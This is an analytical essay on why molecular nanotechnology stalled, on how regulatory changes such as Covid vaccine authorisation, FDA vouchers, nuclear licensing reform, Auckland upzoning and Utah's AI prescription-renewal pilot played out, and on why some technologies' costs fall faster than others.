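Proponents also disagreed about how to build the first factory. Freitas wanted to start with scanning probe microscopes, whose sharp tips can move single atoms. This approach is slow as well as chemically difficult. A probe that placed one atom a second would take about 1.6 million years to build a billionth of a gram of carbon. Drexler preferred to start with soft molecular machines, which need water, and use them to make harder ones. Jones couldn't see how to make that transition, because the harder machines must exclude water.

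He thought Drexler's design was the least likely of the available approaches to produce results, though he did not claim that it broke the laws of physics.

### Whether politics and money held it back

Many proponents of molecular nanotechnology blame how governments spent their money. President Bill Clinton proposed the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and Works in Progress quotes a planning document that described building large structures "atom by atom". Once the programme began, it defined nanotechnology as the control of matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, so researchers who made fine powders and coatings could apply for the money. The programme had a budget of more than $1.5 billion for 2015, but no focused effort on molecular manufacturing.

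Direct work on Drexler's goal received very little support. The Nanofactory Collaboration valued its members' time and equipment at about $200,000 a year from 2001 to 2007 and $800,000 a year from 2008 to 2010. Most of the increase came from a British public grant for Moriarty's experiments. The total was less than $4 million over ten years, while a single modern chip factory costs at least $20 billion. The group wanted a modest $1 million to $5 million a year.

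Proponents of molecular nanotechnology can fairly say that hardly anyone has tested it in a laboratory. They also argue that the possible benefits would justify a large investment even if success is unlikely. Works in Progress estimates that if the technology had even a 1% chance of doubling the world economy, bringing it forward by a year would be worth about a trillion dollars.

Hostile politics is a less convincing explanation. American critics had no power over laboratories in other countries, and Jones asks why China wouldn't have developed the technology by now if it were easy. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* questions whether a lack of money explains the missing experiments. Google and NASA were funding Singularity University, which taught about the expected results of such technologies, so supporters should have been able to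 find money for experiments too.

Jones, who sat on public funding panels, said that few scientists applied for grants in molecular nanotechnology because few thought it had any chance of working. He would have rejected a $50 million development programme but offered $2 million for preliminary studies. Scientists wanted experimental evidence before taking the idea seriously, and few would do the experiments until they took it seriously, though a patient funder might have broken this circle.

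But much of the research that Drexler considered useful did get funded. Protein engineering, DNA nanotechnology and scanning probe microscopy were active fields, and in 2003 he counted work of this kind as progress towards molecular manufacturing. He complained that nobody was coordinating it. More money would probably have settled some of Jones's questions, but a shortage of money alone is unlikely to explain why Kurzweil's date passed without even a simple nanofactory.

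### What researchers built instead

Jones now suspects the engineering model itself was wrong. Cells use Brownian motion and sticky surfaces instead of trying to overcome them. Molecules bump around until matching ones meet and stick together, and proteins move things by changing shape. Several of the most successful kinds of nanotechnology work in a similar way.

DNA nanotechnology, which the chemist Ned Seeman founded, uses DNA as a building material. Strands stick to other strands with matching sequences, so a designer can choose sequences that make the strands fold into a planned shape when mixed in water. This is probably the closest anyone has come to controlling matter digitally, though only with a narrow range of materials. In about 2025, Jones still described it as a laboratory technique without mass applications. Some researchers hope to use folded DNA as the frame and moving parts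 of a molecular 3D printer.

Chemists have also made molecular motors. According to Contrary Research's *The Prospects of Molecular Manufacturing* (2023), Jean-Pierre Sauvage linked two ring-shaped molecules in 1983, Fraser Stoddart later made a ring turn on a molecular axle, and Bernard Feringa made a rotor that kept spinning in one direction in 1999. The three shared a Nobel Prize in 2016. All three used ordinary chemistry rather than placing atoms one at a time. Jones puts the motors at the same laboratory stage as DNA structures.

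Lipid nanoparticles have had the most commercial success. These fatty capsules assemble themselves around messenger RNA, protect it in the body and help it enter cells. Moderna and BioNTech used them in their Covid vaccines. They are products of nanotechnology, but they can't build anything to a design.

Scanning probes are closer to what Drexler had in mind. Researchers at IBM used one to spell the company's name in individual atoms, and in 2003 another team used one to make and break bonds in silicon. Scaling this up has been much harder. In 2025 the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing published what the Nanofactory Collaboration calls the first comprehensive account of an experimental route to a working nanofactory. Proponents were still planning the route in the year Kurzweil had expected the technology to be complete.

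Each of these technologies has some of the abilities that a nanofactory would need:

| Technology | Builds to a detailed plan | Works without water | Makes many copies at once | Can make more of its own machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribosomes in a living cell | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with the rest of the cell |
| DNA structures | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lipid particles | No | No | Yes | No |
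| Scanning probes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Proposed nanofactory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Protein design, the starting point of Drexler's 1981 plan, has also advanced quickly, and by November 2026 general-purpose AI models could design proteins that bound to chosen targets. But binding to a molecule is still a long way from picking it up and attaching it in the right place.

The success of soft, water-based methods fits Jones's view that Drexler copied the wrong kind of machine, but doesn't prove it, because those methods had living cells to imitate and much more funding. Practical difficulty has the best support of the three explanations. Probes can place atoms mechanically, but nobody has made the process fast, parallel and reliable enough for manufacturing. There have been too few experiments to tell whether rigid machines need better engineering or are a bad way to work at this scale.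 Better design tools would help much more if the problem is engineering, so the answer also affects whether advanced AI could revive the programme.

### Why there is no cost curve to extrapolate

Wright's law predicts future costs from the cost of earlier units and how fast that cost has fallen. Molecular manufacturing has no earlier units, so a forecaster has to invent both numbers.

Suppose the first kilogram of molecularly manufactured product cost $1 billion and proponents hoped to reach 50 cents. If the cost fell by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, reaching that target would take 96 doublings, by which point factories would have made about 13,000 times the mass of the Earth. At the transistor's learning rate of 44%, it would take only 37 doublings and about 130 million tonnes, less than a tenth of the world's annual steel production. There is no evidence from molecular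 manufacturing to support either rate or the starting price.

Proponents would object that they expect costs to fall because factories copy themselves, not because workers gain experience. If a factory could double in three hours, equipment might become cheap within weeks. But engineers would first have to build a factory that could copy itself, and the projected cost per kilogram doesn't show how long that would take or how much it would cost.

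Kurzweil noted that the smallest features engineers could make were shrinking about fourfold in each dimension every decade, which would take most of electronics and many machines below 100 nanometres by the 2020s. Chip features kept shrinking, but lithography shapes material in bulk. It doesn't individually place the tens of thousands of atoms that today's transistors still contain. The trend measured how small chipmakers could print, and it couldn't be used to predict when someone would learn to build with single molecules.

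## What happened when regulators changed the rules

Nanofactories still don't exist, although nobody needed a regulator's approval to develop one. Nuclear power, house building and drug development faced stricter rules over the years, but so much else changed at the same time that it is hard to say how much the rules mattered. An abrupt rule change offers better evidence, because researchers can compare the results with what happened before, or with places that kept the old rules.

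People who complain about regulation may mean different costs. One is the cost of waiting for officials to decide. Another, often far larger, is the cost of meeting the standard they apply. Some of that spending buys evidence that doctors, insurers or lenders would demand anyway. Hiring more officials or setting them deadlines shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the cost of meeting the standard.

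### Covid vaccines in 2020

Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid virus on 11 January 2020, and the FDA authorised the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, eleven months later. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years. Researchers had a head start because they had already studied related viruses and spent decades developing messenger RNA.

Companies also overlapped steps that they usually do in sequence. A drug company normally waits for the results of one trial phase before paying for the next, since most candidates fail. Moderna started phase 3 in July 2020 while still following its phase 2 volunteers. Manufacturers made millions of doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. No rule had stopped them from doing this with earlier products, but it was usually a bad bet.

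Public money reduced the financial risk of developing Covid-19 vaccines. The American government promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA authorised its vaccine, and committed about $2.5 billion to Moderna for development and its first 100 million doses.

High infection rates helped too, because a vaccine trial can't finish until enough participants have fallen ill:

$$\text{follow-up needed} = \frac{\text{cases needed}}{\text{participants} \times \text{yearly infection rate}}$$

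In Pfizer's main analysis, 162 of about 17,500 people on placebo caught Covid, compared with eight of about 17,400 on the vaccine. Researchers followed participants for an average of six and a half weeks, starting a week after the second dose. At a tenth of the infection rate, collecting as many cases would have taken about 15 months of follow-up per person.

The FDA's contribution was smaller but still important. It reviewed Pfizer's application in three weeks, while American Action Forum's *Assessing the FDA’s Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Program* gives the standard time for a new drug as 10 to 12 months. It also accepted a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose, compared with about six for full approval. Together, these changes saved at most about 15 months, which explains only part of the gap between eleven months and the decade that a new drug typically takes.

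The agency still wanted large randomised trials, the most expensive part of its standard, and it required a vaccine to prevent at least half of cases. It mainly gave up longer follow-up. In 2021 doctors found that the messenger RNA vaccines occasionally caused inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men. A longer trial probably wouldn't have revealed this. Pfizer's trial gave the vaccine to about 22,000 people, so it would probably have missed a side effect that affects one person in 50,000, however long it lasted.

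### Approving drugs on indirect measures

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, when people with AIDS were dying before trials could finish. It lowers the initial standard of evidence. A company can win approval by showing that its drug improves an indirect measure, such as the amount of virus in the blood or the size of a tumour, if that measure is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm that benefit while it sells the drug.

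Early approval worked well for HIV drugs, where the amount of virus turned out to be a good guide to survival. In cancer, an FDA review of the first 25 years found that companies had confirmed a benefit for 55% of the uses approved early, a median of 3.4 years after that approval. Patients got those drugs years sooner, which saved them more time than an instant review of the final evidence would have.

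Other drugs turned out not to help. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, because fewer women who took it gave birth before 37 weeks. Results from a trial of about 1,700 women, reported in 2019, showed that it made no difference. The FDA didn't get the drug off the market until 2023. A law passed in late 2022 lets the agency require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval, and speeds up withdrawals.

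The drug-policy researcher Aaron Kesselheim and two colleagues examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of them, yet the FDA had given 29 full approval, sometimes accepting another indirect measure as confirmation. More ineffective drugs get approved when indirect measures are poor predictors of benefit to patients.

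Insurers sometimes demand evidence that the regulator did not require. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, although one of its two main trials had found no benefit. Sales that year came to about $3 million. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, then refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and its manufacturer, Biogen, abandoned it in 2024. But American insurers usually pay for cancer drugs once the FDA approves them, so insurers can't be relied on to replace the regulator.

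### Faster drug reviews in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the FDA announced its best-known recent reform, vouchers that promise a decision one or two months after a company files a complete drug application. Agency staff still review the evidence, and a panel from several disciplines discusses their recommendation, according to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*. Officials can take longer if they find problems. The FDA announced the first decision on 9 December 2025, when fewer than 20 products had vouchers, and was still approving drugs through the program in July 2026.

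Saving ten months would shorten a ten-year development process by about 8%. It would do little to reduce the cost of developing a drug, because the company has already paid for the trials before the review begins. But if a drug earns $1 billion a year and its patent still expires on the same date, ten more months on the market would bring in more than $800 million in sales. A voucher is therefore valuable to the company that receives it, so it matters a lot who gets one.

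That choice has drawn most of the criticism. Companies can qualify by making drugs more affordable or by manufacturing them in the United States, as well as by meeting a medical need. In a letter published by CSPI (2026), a consumer group, the signatories object that such criteria politicise the selection and that rushed reviews put patients at risk. BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* reports that experts still found the selection process unclear and that the agency had not answered several questions from Congress.

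A separate FDA plan could lower the cost of meeting the standard. In April 2025 the agency said it would phase out required animal tests for antibodies and some other drugs, in favour of computer models and laboratory-grown human tissue. If these replacements predict harm less well than animal tests do, volunteers in the first human trials will face more risk.

### American nuclear licensing since 2025

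Nuclear reform shows most clearly how little a faster decision can achieve by itself. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to license reactors faster and rewrite its rules. In March 2026 the commission issued its first construction approval for a commercial reactor in ten years, as NRC (2026) announced. Two more plants had permits by mid-November:

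| Plant | Output | Applied | Permit | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer 1, Wyoming | 345 MW | March 2024 | March 2026 | Foundation work begun, main contractor leaving |
| Clinch River, Tennessee | 300 MW | May 2025 | September 2026 | No construction date |
| Long Mott, Texas | 320 MW | March 2025 | November 2026 | No decision to build |

The reviews did get faster. The Kemmerer review took 18 months instead of the 27 first planned, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*. The Clinch River review took 14 months, four fewer than scheduled.

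The commission did this mostly under its existing rules. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) describes a rule from October 2026 as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under Trump's order, and two of the three plants already had their permits by then. Kemmerer's review had begun a year before Trump signed the order. The head of X-energy, which designed the Long Mott reactors, partly credited reforms that Congress had required over the previous six years.

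The permits have led to little construction so far. World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) reports that the owner of Clinch River is still negotiating who will share the cost. The chemical company Dow expects to consider a preliminary investment decision on Long Mott in 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). Both plants still need operating licences. Even if all three projects go ahead, together they will produce less power than one of the new reactors at Vogtle.

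The Kemmerer plant is the furthest along. Its main contractor, Bechtel, began the foundations but left in September 2026 after failing to agree terms for the next phase with the developer, TerraPower. *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo* (Meadows, 2026) reports that TerraPower had not named a replacement by mid-October. TerraPower still expects the plant to enter service in 2031, according to *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates' Natrium nuclear power plant project* (Bleizeffer, 2026). If the plant meets that date, the nine months saved on the review will have shortened the time from application to operation by about a tenth.

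More concrete has gone into Hermes, a test reactor in Tennessee that got its permit in December 2023, long before the order. Its developer, Kairos Power, poured the first safety-related concrete in May 2025, according to Nuclear News' *First concrete marks start of safety-related construction for Hermes test reactor* (2025). *From theory to reality* (Piercy, 2026) describes a visit to the site a year later, when dozens of pilings were in place. Kairos also took 17 months to go from permits to breaking ground on a second plant, Hermes 2. A developer can evidently take as long to prepare for construction as the NRC now takes to complete a permit review.

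Four microreactors started a self-sustaining chain reaction by 4 July 2026 with authorisation from the Department of Energy rather than the NRC (World Nuclear News, *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline*, 2026). The first did so at zero power, which tests the physics but generates no useful electricity. Under the October rule, companies can use evidence from such projects when they apply for commercial licences, though the NRC says it will still judge safety independently.

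Two of the changes could affect safety as well as speed. In November the commission limited its independent safety committee to novel or safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). It has also proposed much broader revisions, including a 553-page licensing rule that Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, calls possibly the most consequential in a generation. Unlike faster reviews, these revisions could reduce the cost of meeting the standard. Serious accidents are so rare that it would take many years of operation to show whether the new rules are less safe.

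### Auckland's 2016 zoning reform

In 2016 Auckland, New Zealand's largest city, allowed medium- or high-density housing on about three-quarters of its residential land, a change known as upzoning. Greenaway-McGrevy says in *Causes and Consequences of Zoning Reform in Auckland* that an earlier merger of local councils into one authority helped make the change possible.

*Can zoning reform increase housing construction?* (Greenaway-McGrevy, 2025) estimates the effect by comparing Auckland with a "synthetic" Auckland, a weighted mix of other places chosen to resemble the city before the reform. Within five years, permits for new homes per person roughly doubled relative to this comparison. After seven years Auckland had issued 112,300 permits, and Greenaway-McGrevy estimates that 52,200 of them resulted from the reform.

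The economists Cameron Murray and Tim Helm dispute that the reform increased building. In Fresh Economic Thinking's *The Auckland myth*, they argue that an earlier, widely cited paper by Greenaway-McGrevy and Peter Phillips used a flawed method and that the data contradict it. The working paper *Dispelling myths* replies that the critics misinterpreted the methods and analysed unsuitable data. It also cites three studies that found more housing and lower rents.

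Upzoning can move construction around a city without increasing it, which complicates studies of this kind. If a builder puts ten flats in an upzoned street instead of in a neighbouring street with the old rules, the gap between the two streets grows by twenty flats, but the city gains none. Counting permits across the whole city, as the synthetic comparison does, avoids this mistake. The estimate could still be wrong if builders moved to Auckland from the places in the comparison, or if something else affected construction in Auckland at the same time.

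State-built homes also increased threefold, and Greenaway-McGrevy said at a 2025 forum that public building and the zoning reform had reinforced each other, according to Hibiscus Coast App's *Experts Urge Evidence-Led Housing Reform* (2025). So the reform probably increased building substantially, but crediting it with exactly 46% of the permits is too precise. The estimate also counts permits, some of which never become homes, and it doesn't show that builders needed less labour per home. Upzoning can make homes cheaper by spreading the price of land over more of them, even if construction productivity stays flat.

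### Utah's AI prescribing pilot

Since 2024, Utah has been able to suspend certain laws temporarily for AI experiments. In January 2026 it announced that an AI system from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce calls this the first such programme that any American state has approved (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

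In Utah's pilot program, Doctronic's AI can renew only drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed, for up to 90 days at a time. A human still makes the original diagnosis, but patients lose a routine human check at renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts the number of eligible drugs at 191.

A physician must review Doctronic's first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drug, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Reviewers then check about 10% of cases, and eventually make only random audits, HLTH (2026) reports. Doctronic must also send the state monthly figures.

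The early reviews can catch common mistakes but would probably miss rare ones. If the system made one dangerous error in every 1,000 renewals, 250 reviews would have only a 22% chance of including one. Once only 10% of renewals are reviewed, it would take about 30,000 renewals to raise the chance to 95%. That is a reasonable risk for repeat prescriptions of familiar drugs, and the state can end the experiment if the results are poor. The same approach would be a poor way to license a reactor, because a single serious failure could do enormous harm.

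### The harms behind the rules

Many of these rules were responses to deaths. In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it without a safety test, which no law required. The product killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The following year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe, and the thalidomide disaster led to the stricter law of 1962.

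Rushed approval can also miss manufacturing faults, even when the product itself works. In April 1955 the American government licensed the polio vaccine within hours of the announcement that it had succeeded in a large trial. One manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, then sold batches containing live virus, which gave about 40,000 children polio, paralysed 200 and killed ten. In 2021 a Baltimore factory contaminated up to 15 million doses' worth of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine, but none of it reached patients because the FDA had not yet cleared the factory.

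In the 1990s New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with general performance goals, and builders began to use untreated timber in walls that let in rain. Consultants estimated in 2009 that about 42,000 homes had failed and that repairs would cost about NZ$11 billion. The country had tightened its building rules again before Auckland's 2016 rezoning plan, which let builders put more homes on a plot but did not relax the requirement to keep rain out.

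## Why some technologies get cheaper faster than others

Regulation can't explain all the differences between these industries, because their products differ too. A large reactor delivers as much power as about 2.5 million solar panels in full sunshine. It also has far more interacting parts than a panel and has to suit the ground it stands on. Researchers have tried to use features like these to explain learning rates (the percentage fall in unit cost with each doubling of cumulative production).

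### How linked parts slow improvement

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, modelled a technology as a set of parts whose costs add up to the total. A part can be a physical component or a step in a process. Changing one part can also change the cost of others, as when longer blades on a wind turbine call for a stronger tower. Improvement happens by trial and error:

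1. An engineer picks a part at random.
2. The engineer finds every part that a change would affect, including the part itself. This group has $d$ members.
3. Each part in the group gets a new random cost between zero and a fixed maximum.
4. If the group's total cost falls, the engineer keeps the change. Otherwise the old costs stay.

Suppose a part affects nothing else and already costs a tenth of the maximum. If each new design is equally likely to have any cost between zero and the maximum, one in ten will be cheaper, and a cheaper design will halve the cost on average. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so in the long run cost falls in inverse proportion to the number of designs tried.

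When parts are linked, the engineer has to find a whole set of new costs with a lower total. If each part costs a tenth of its maximum, the chance is about one in 220 for a group of three and one in 3.6 million for a group of ten. After many attempts, $t$, the cost of the technology follows

$$\text{cost} \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d^*)}$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part, and it equals 1 when all costs are equally likely. The other term, $d^*$, is the design complexity, which is simply $d$ when every part affects the same number of others. If attempts grow in proportion to cumulative production, this is Wright's law with a learning rate of $1 - 2^{-1/(\gamma d^*)}$. With $\gamma$ at 1, it gives these results:

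| Design complexity | Learning rate | Increase in attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2-fold |
| 3 | 21% | 8-fold |
| 10 | 7% | 1,024-fold |

The number of parts doesn't affect the long-run rate of improvement. A product with thousands of parts can improve quickly if each part affects few others, though the improvement takes longer to start.

In most real designs, some parts have more links than others. A part can also get cheaper when an engineer works on a different part that affects it, so the easiest way to improve a part is through the smallest group of linked parts that includes it. Design complexity is the size of that group for the part that is hardest to improve.

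That part gradually comes to make up most of the total cost. Suppose a product costs $100, split equally between an easy part with a complexity of 2 and a hard one with a complexity of 4. With each doubling of attempts, the easy part gets 29% cheaper and the hard one 16%. After ten doublings, the easy part costs $1.56 and the hard one $8.84, which is 85% of the total. Making the easy part free would then save only 15%. Something similar happened to American rooftop solar systems, where panels got cheaper much faster than everything else.

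The model may also explain why some costs fall steadily and others in jumps. If a single part limits overall improvement, engineers rarely manage to improve it, but each success cuts the total cost sharply. If several parts are equally hard to improve, their improvements average out and the total cost falls more steadily.

Some of the model's assumptions matter a lot for slow industries. Its engineers try changes at random and learn nothing from earlier attempts, though McNerney and colleagues accept that real designers should do better. Costs in the model can fall towards zero, but a house can't cost less than its timber and concrete. And because the engineers reject every change that raises costs, the model can't produce a negative learning rate, so it could explain why reactors improve slowly but not why American ones became more expensive.

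### Evidence on design complexity

Chips may get cheaper faster because they process information rather than power. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, describe an argument by the researcher Whitney. A chip works at very low power, so designers can make each circuit draw almost no power from the one before it, and changing one barely disturbs its neighbours. An engine handles so much power that side effects from one part can seriously disturb another. Limits on weight and size also push its designers to make one part do several jobs.

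Basnet and Magee tested whether technologies with more of these interactions improve more slowly. For each of 27 technologies, they counted how often six words that often signal unwanted interactions, including "prevent", "fail" and "overcome", appeared in text from the 100 most-cited patents. Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation was 0.56, so the word count accounts for about 31% of the variation in yearly improvement rates, which ranged from 3% to 65%.

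The word count is a doubtful measure of complexity, though. MRI and CT scanners had some of the lowest counts, while flywheels and milling machines had some of the highest. Few engineers would call a flywheel more complex than an MRI scanner. Inventors may also write about disadvantages and failures more often in fields where progress is hard, whether or not complexity is the cause.

Basnet and Magee attribute some of the remaining variation to scaling, meaning how much performance improves when designers change a dimension such as size. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) puts this effect at least three times higher for chips than for combustion engines. Chips improve about seven times as fast as engines, so differences in complexity, meaning how many links there are between parts, would explain a factor of at most 2.3. This comparison suggests that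 chips improve faster more because of shrinking than because their parts have few links, though two technologies are too few to test the idea.

### Standard and customised products

Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt, in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), considered both design complexity and the need for customisation. They compared 12 low-carbon technologies, according to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020). Engineers can't fully simulate a very complex technology or test it in a laboratory, so they have to wait for experience with finished plants. With a customised product, much of what they learn in one place may be useless in the next.

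The two researchers explained their categories to the podcast host David Roberts, in *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?* Each technology falls into one of three types:

| Type | Design and customisation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple and standardised | Solar panels, LEDs |
| 2 | Fairly complex, or adapted from a standard platform, or both | Wind turbines, rooftop solar systems |
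| 3 | Very complex, or different for each site, or both | Nuclear plants, biomass plants, building retrofits |

Schmidt judges a technology's complexity by whether replacing one part means changing many others. A phone has plenty of parts, but it could take a larger battery of the same voltage without other changes.

Schmidt added, from research he hadn't yet published, that high learning rates seem to require some complexity in the manufacturing process. A solar panel is a simple product, but making one takes hundreds of steps, and manufacturers can improve each of them. A stone axe takes perhaps five steps, so even automating them couldn't make it much cheaper.

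Technologies can also change type. Wind turbine makers began with many designs for local conditions and later moved to standard platforms with small adjustments. The need for customisation therefore depends on both the technology and how companies and regulators organise the industry.

### Whether small products learn faster

*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compared the learning rates of energy technologies with the size of a single unit, from small devices to power plants of around 1,000 megawatts. Smaller units tended to have higher learning rates, and size accounted for 33% of the variation. Large plants can get cheaper per watt just because builders make each one bigger. Size still accounted for 33% of the variation when the team removed that effect and counted units instead of total capacity. The IPCC's Figure 5.15 shows the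 same tendency across 41 technologies, using data from Bart Sweerts and colleagues.

That still leaves two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Sweerts and his colleagues also warn that the potential for learning by doing changes as a technology matures (University of Amsterdam, *Think small learn fast might be the way to go*, 2020). A comparison between a new kind of gadget and an old type of power plant may therefore partly reflect their difference in age.

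A company that builds 1,000 megawatts of solar capacity repeats its work 2.5 million times, whereas a company that builds a reactor of that size does the work once. The solar company can also test a change on a few panels and discard them if the change fails. But more repetition should mainly produce more doublings of cumulative output, and the learning rate measures the saving from each doubling. Something else about small products must raise the rate, and simpler design is one candidate. Among the energy-using devices that Wilson and colleagues examined, unit price accounted for 77% of the variation in the number of parts. Because cheap, small products also tend to be simple, the data don't isolate the effect of size.

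Building large projects from small units seems to make them less risky. Among 350 electricity projects, cost overruns tended to be worse in larger hydroelectric, nuclear and fossil-fuel plants, but milder in larger solar and wind farms.

Engineers can't always choose to build small. Wilson and colleagues point out that long-haul flights, steel and cement have no small-scale substitutes. Building bigger can also save money. It accounted for almost three-quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970.

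### Learning split among rival designs

An experience curve also depends on whose production is counted. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) examines electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen. The older alkaline design has long served the chlorine industry. The newer PEM design uses a membrane coated with platinum and iridium, so its makers need different materials and equipment.

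The researchers calculated what it would take to halve the cost of PEM stacks, the core of the electrolyzer, from $600 to $300 per kilowatt. At their assumed learning rate of 20%, cumulative production has to grow 8.6-fold. PEM makers have installed only about 1 gigawatt, so if they learn only from their own production, they reach the target at about 9 gigawatts and $3 billion of sales. If PEM and alkaline electrolyzers share one learning curve, the starting point is 24 gigawatts, nearly all of it alkaline, and halving the cost takes $60 billion of sales.

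Separate learning looks 20 times cheaper here only because a small base doubles quickly, and the $3 billion pays for progress on just one design. If learning happens separately for each design and region, reaching the same cost everywhere takes more money in total than it would with shared learning. A forecaster who picks the wrong curve could badly misjudge how large a subsidy a technology needs.

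When experience in an established industry is split among many firms, costs are higher but don't necessarily fall more slowly. Suppose eight firms each make an eighth of the output and learn nothing from one another. Each firm's cumulative output is three doublings behind the industry's, so with a 20% learning rate its costs are nearly twice what they would be if the firms shared everything they learned. Its costs still fall by 20% each time its cumulative output doubles. Having many small builders may therefore have made American houses more expensive, but it could explain the stagnation after 1970 only if building became more fragmented over time. Land-use rules may have caused such fragmentation.

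### How the cases compare

The table puts the main cases alongside two that fit the theories badly, genome sequencing and mobile homes. The learning times are rough judgements.

| Case | One unit | Repetition | Time to learn whether a change worked | Depends on site | Outside approval | Cost trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A transistor | Billions per chip, millions of chips per design | Months | No | Once per factory | Fell 39% a year, but little since 2012 |
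| Solar panels | About 400 watts | Over a billion a year | Weeks for output, years for durability | No | Not for each panel | Fell over 400-fold since 1980 |
| American rooftop installation | About 7 kilowatts | Many, by separate crews | Weeks | Yes | Each roof | Fell by half, 2010–2024 |
| Nuclear plants | About 1,000 megawatts | A few per design | 5 to 10 years or more | Yes | Each plant | Rose in the United States, halved in South Korea and China |
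| American houses | A house | About a million a year, among many firms | Months | Yes | Each house or development | Rose 18%, 1985–2021 |
| New drugs | An approved drug | None, as each is a new design | About six years of trials | Little | Each drug | Rose about 100-fold, 1950–2010, then flat |
| Genome sequencing | A genome | Hundreds of millions of DNA pieces per run | Days | No | Little for research use | Fell 44% a year, 2001–2022 |
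| American mobile homes | A home | Many, in dozens of small factories | Weeks | Little | One national code | One-off saving |
| Nanofactories | None built | None | Unknown | No | None for research | None |

Repetition alone doesn't make costs fall. Americans build about a million houses a year, yet houses haven't become cheaper to build. The products whose costs fell fastest gave quick results, worked the same way everywhere and didn't need approval for each unit. Because these advantages usually occur together, we can't tell from nine cases which of them matters most.

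Lasting features like these also can't easily explain why a trend changes direction, as when American reactor costs rose or home building stagnated after 1970. Those shifts need a cause that changed at the time, such as stricter rules, new designs or a different mix of firms.

Unlike the other entries in the table, the one for drugs tracks new designs. Copies of an approved drug can be very cheap. Chips would also look less impressive if the table counted the researchers needed for each new generation.

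South Korean reactors became cheaper even though they were large, complex and built on site. Malhotra told Roberts that centralised national programmes in South Korea and France had achieved some learning, though less than solar panels or LEDs. The typology can accommodate the Korean case because repeating one standard design reduced the need for customisation. But the classification then reflects how the country organised its industry as much as the reactor itself.

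Mobile homes have most of the advantages these theories describe, yet moving their construction into factories seems to have brought only a one-off saving. Schmidt's point about manufacturing may explain why, since the factory work is still much like ordinary building.

The cost of genome sequencing fell faster than that of transistors, even though a sequencer combines chemistry, optics and software that all have to work together, which should make it hard to improve. The steepest drop came when manufacturers replaced the whole method, whereas the model of McNerney and colleagues assumes that the links between parts stay the same. Basnet and Magee couldn't include sequencing in their test because chemical formulas in its patents distorted the word counts. Sequencing fits the evidence on small units if the unit is a piece of DNA and not the machine, but a theory is hard to prove wrong if researchers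 can choose the unit after seeing the results.

### Whether the categories only fit the past

The same worry applies to the typology, because Malhotra and Schmidt already knew that solar panels had become cheap when they classed them as simple and standardised. Malhotra calls the typology a heuristic, and *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* calls for systematic, replicable ways to classify technologies.

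A better test is to make forecasts before anyone knows the result. *Projecting future costs of direct air capture for deep decarbonization* (Sievert, Schmidt and Steffen, 2023) did this for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Earlier forecasts had used another technology's learning rate, and Schmidt complained that most used the one for solar panels. The choice matters because, after ten doublings, costs are about three times as high with a 10% learning rate as with a 20% rate.

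*Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture* (2024) assigns each component a learning rate based on experts' judgements of its complexity and customisation. Across three designs, the central estimates for removing and storing a tonne of carbon dioxide are $341 to $374 once the industry can capture a billion tonnes a year. The 90% ranges for the three designs together run from $226 to $835.

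The 2024 study first checked the method against past data. That check shares the typology's weakness if the people rating a technology already know what happened to its cost. But the forecast can still be proved wrong. If the industry reached that scale at $100 a tonne, that would be strong evidence against the method.

### What fusion forecasts assume

Fusion plants would generate electricity from the energy released when small atoms combine. Nobody has built a commercial one, so nobody can measure the technology's learning rate. *Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues, 2026) collected cost estimates from 56 studies. For plants that confine the fuel with magnets, the average estimate was $12.60 a watt for the first plant and $6.10 for the tenth, in 2018 dollars, excluding interest.

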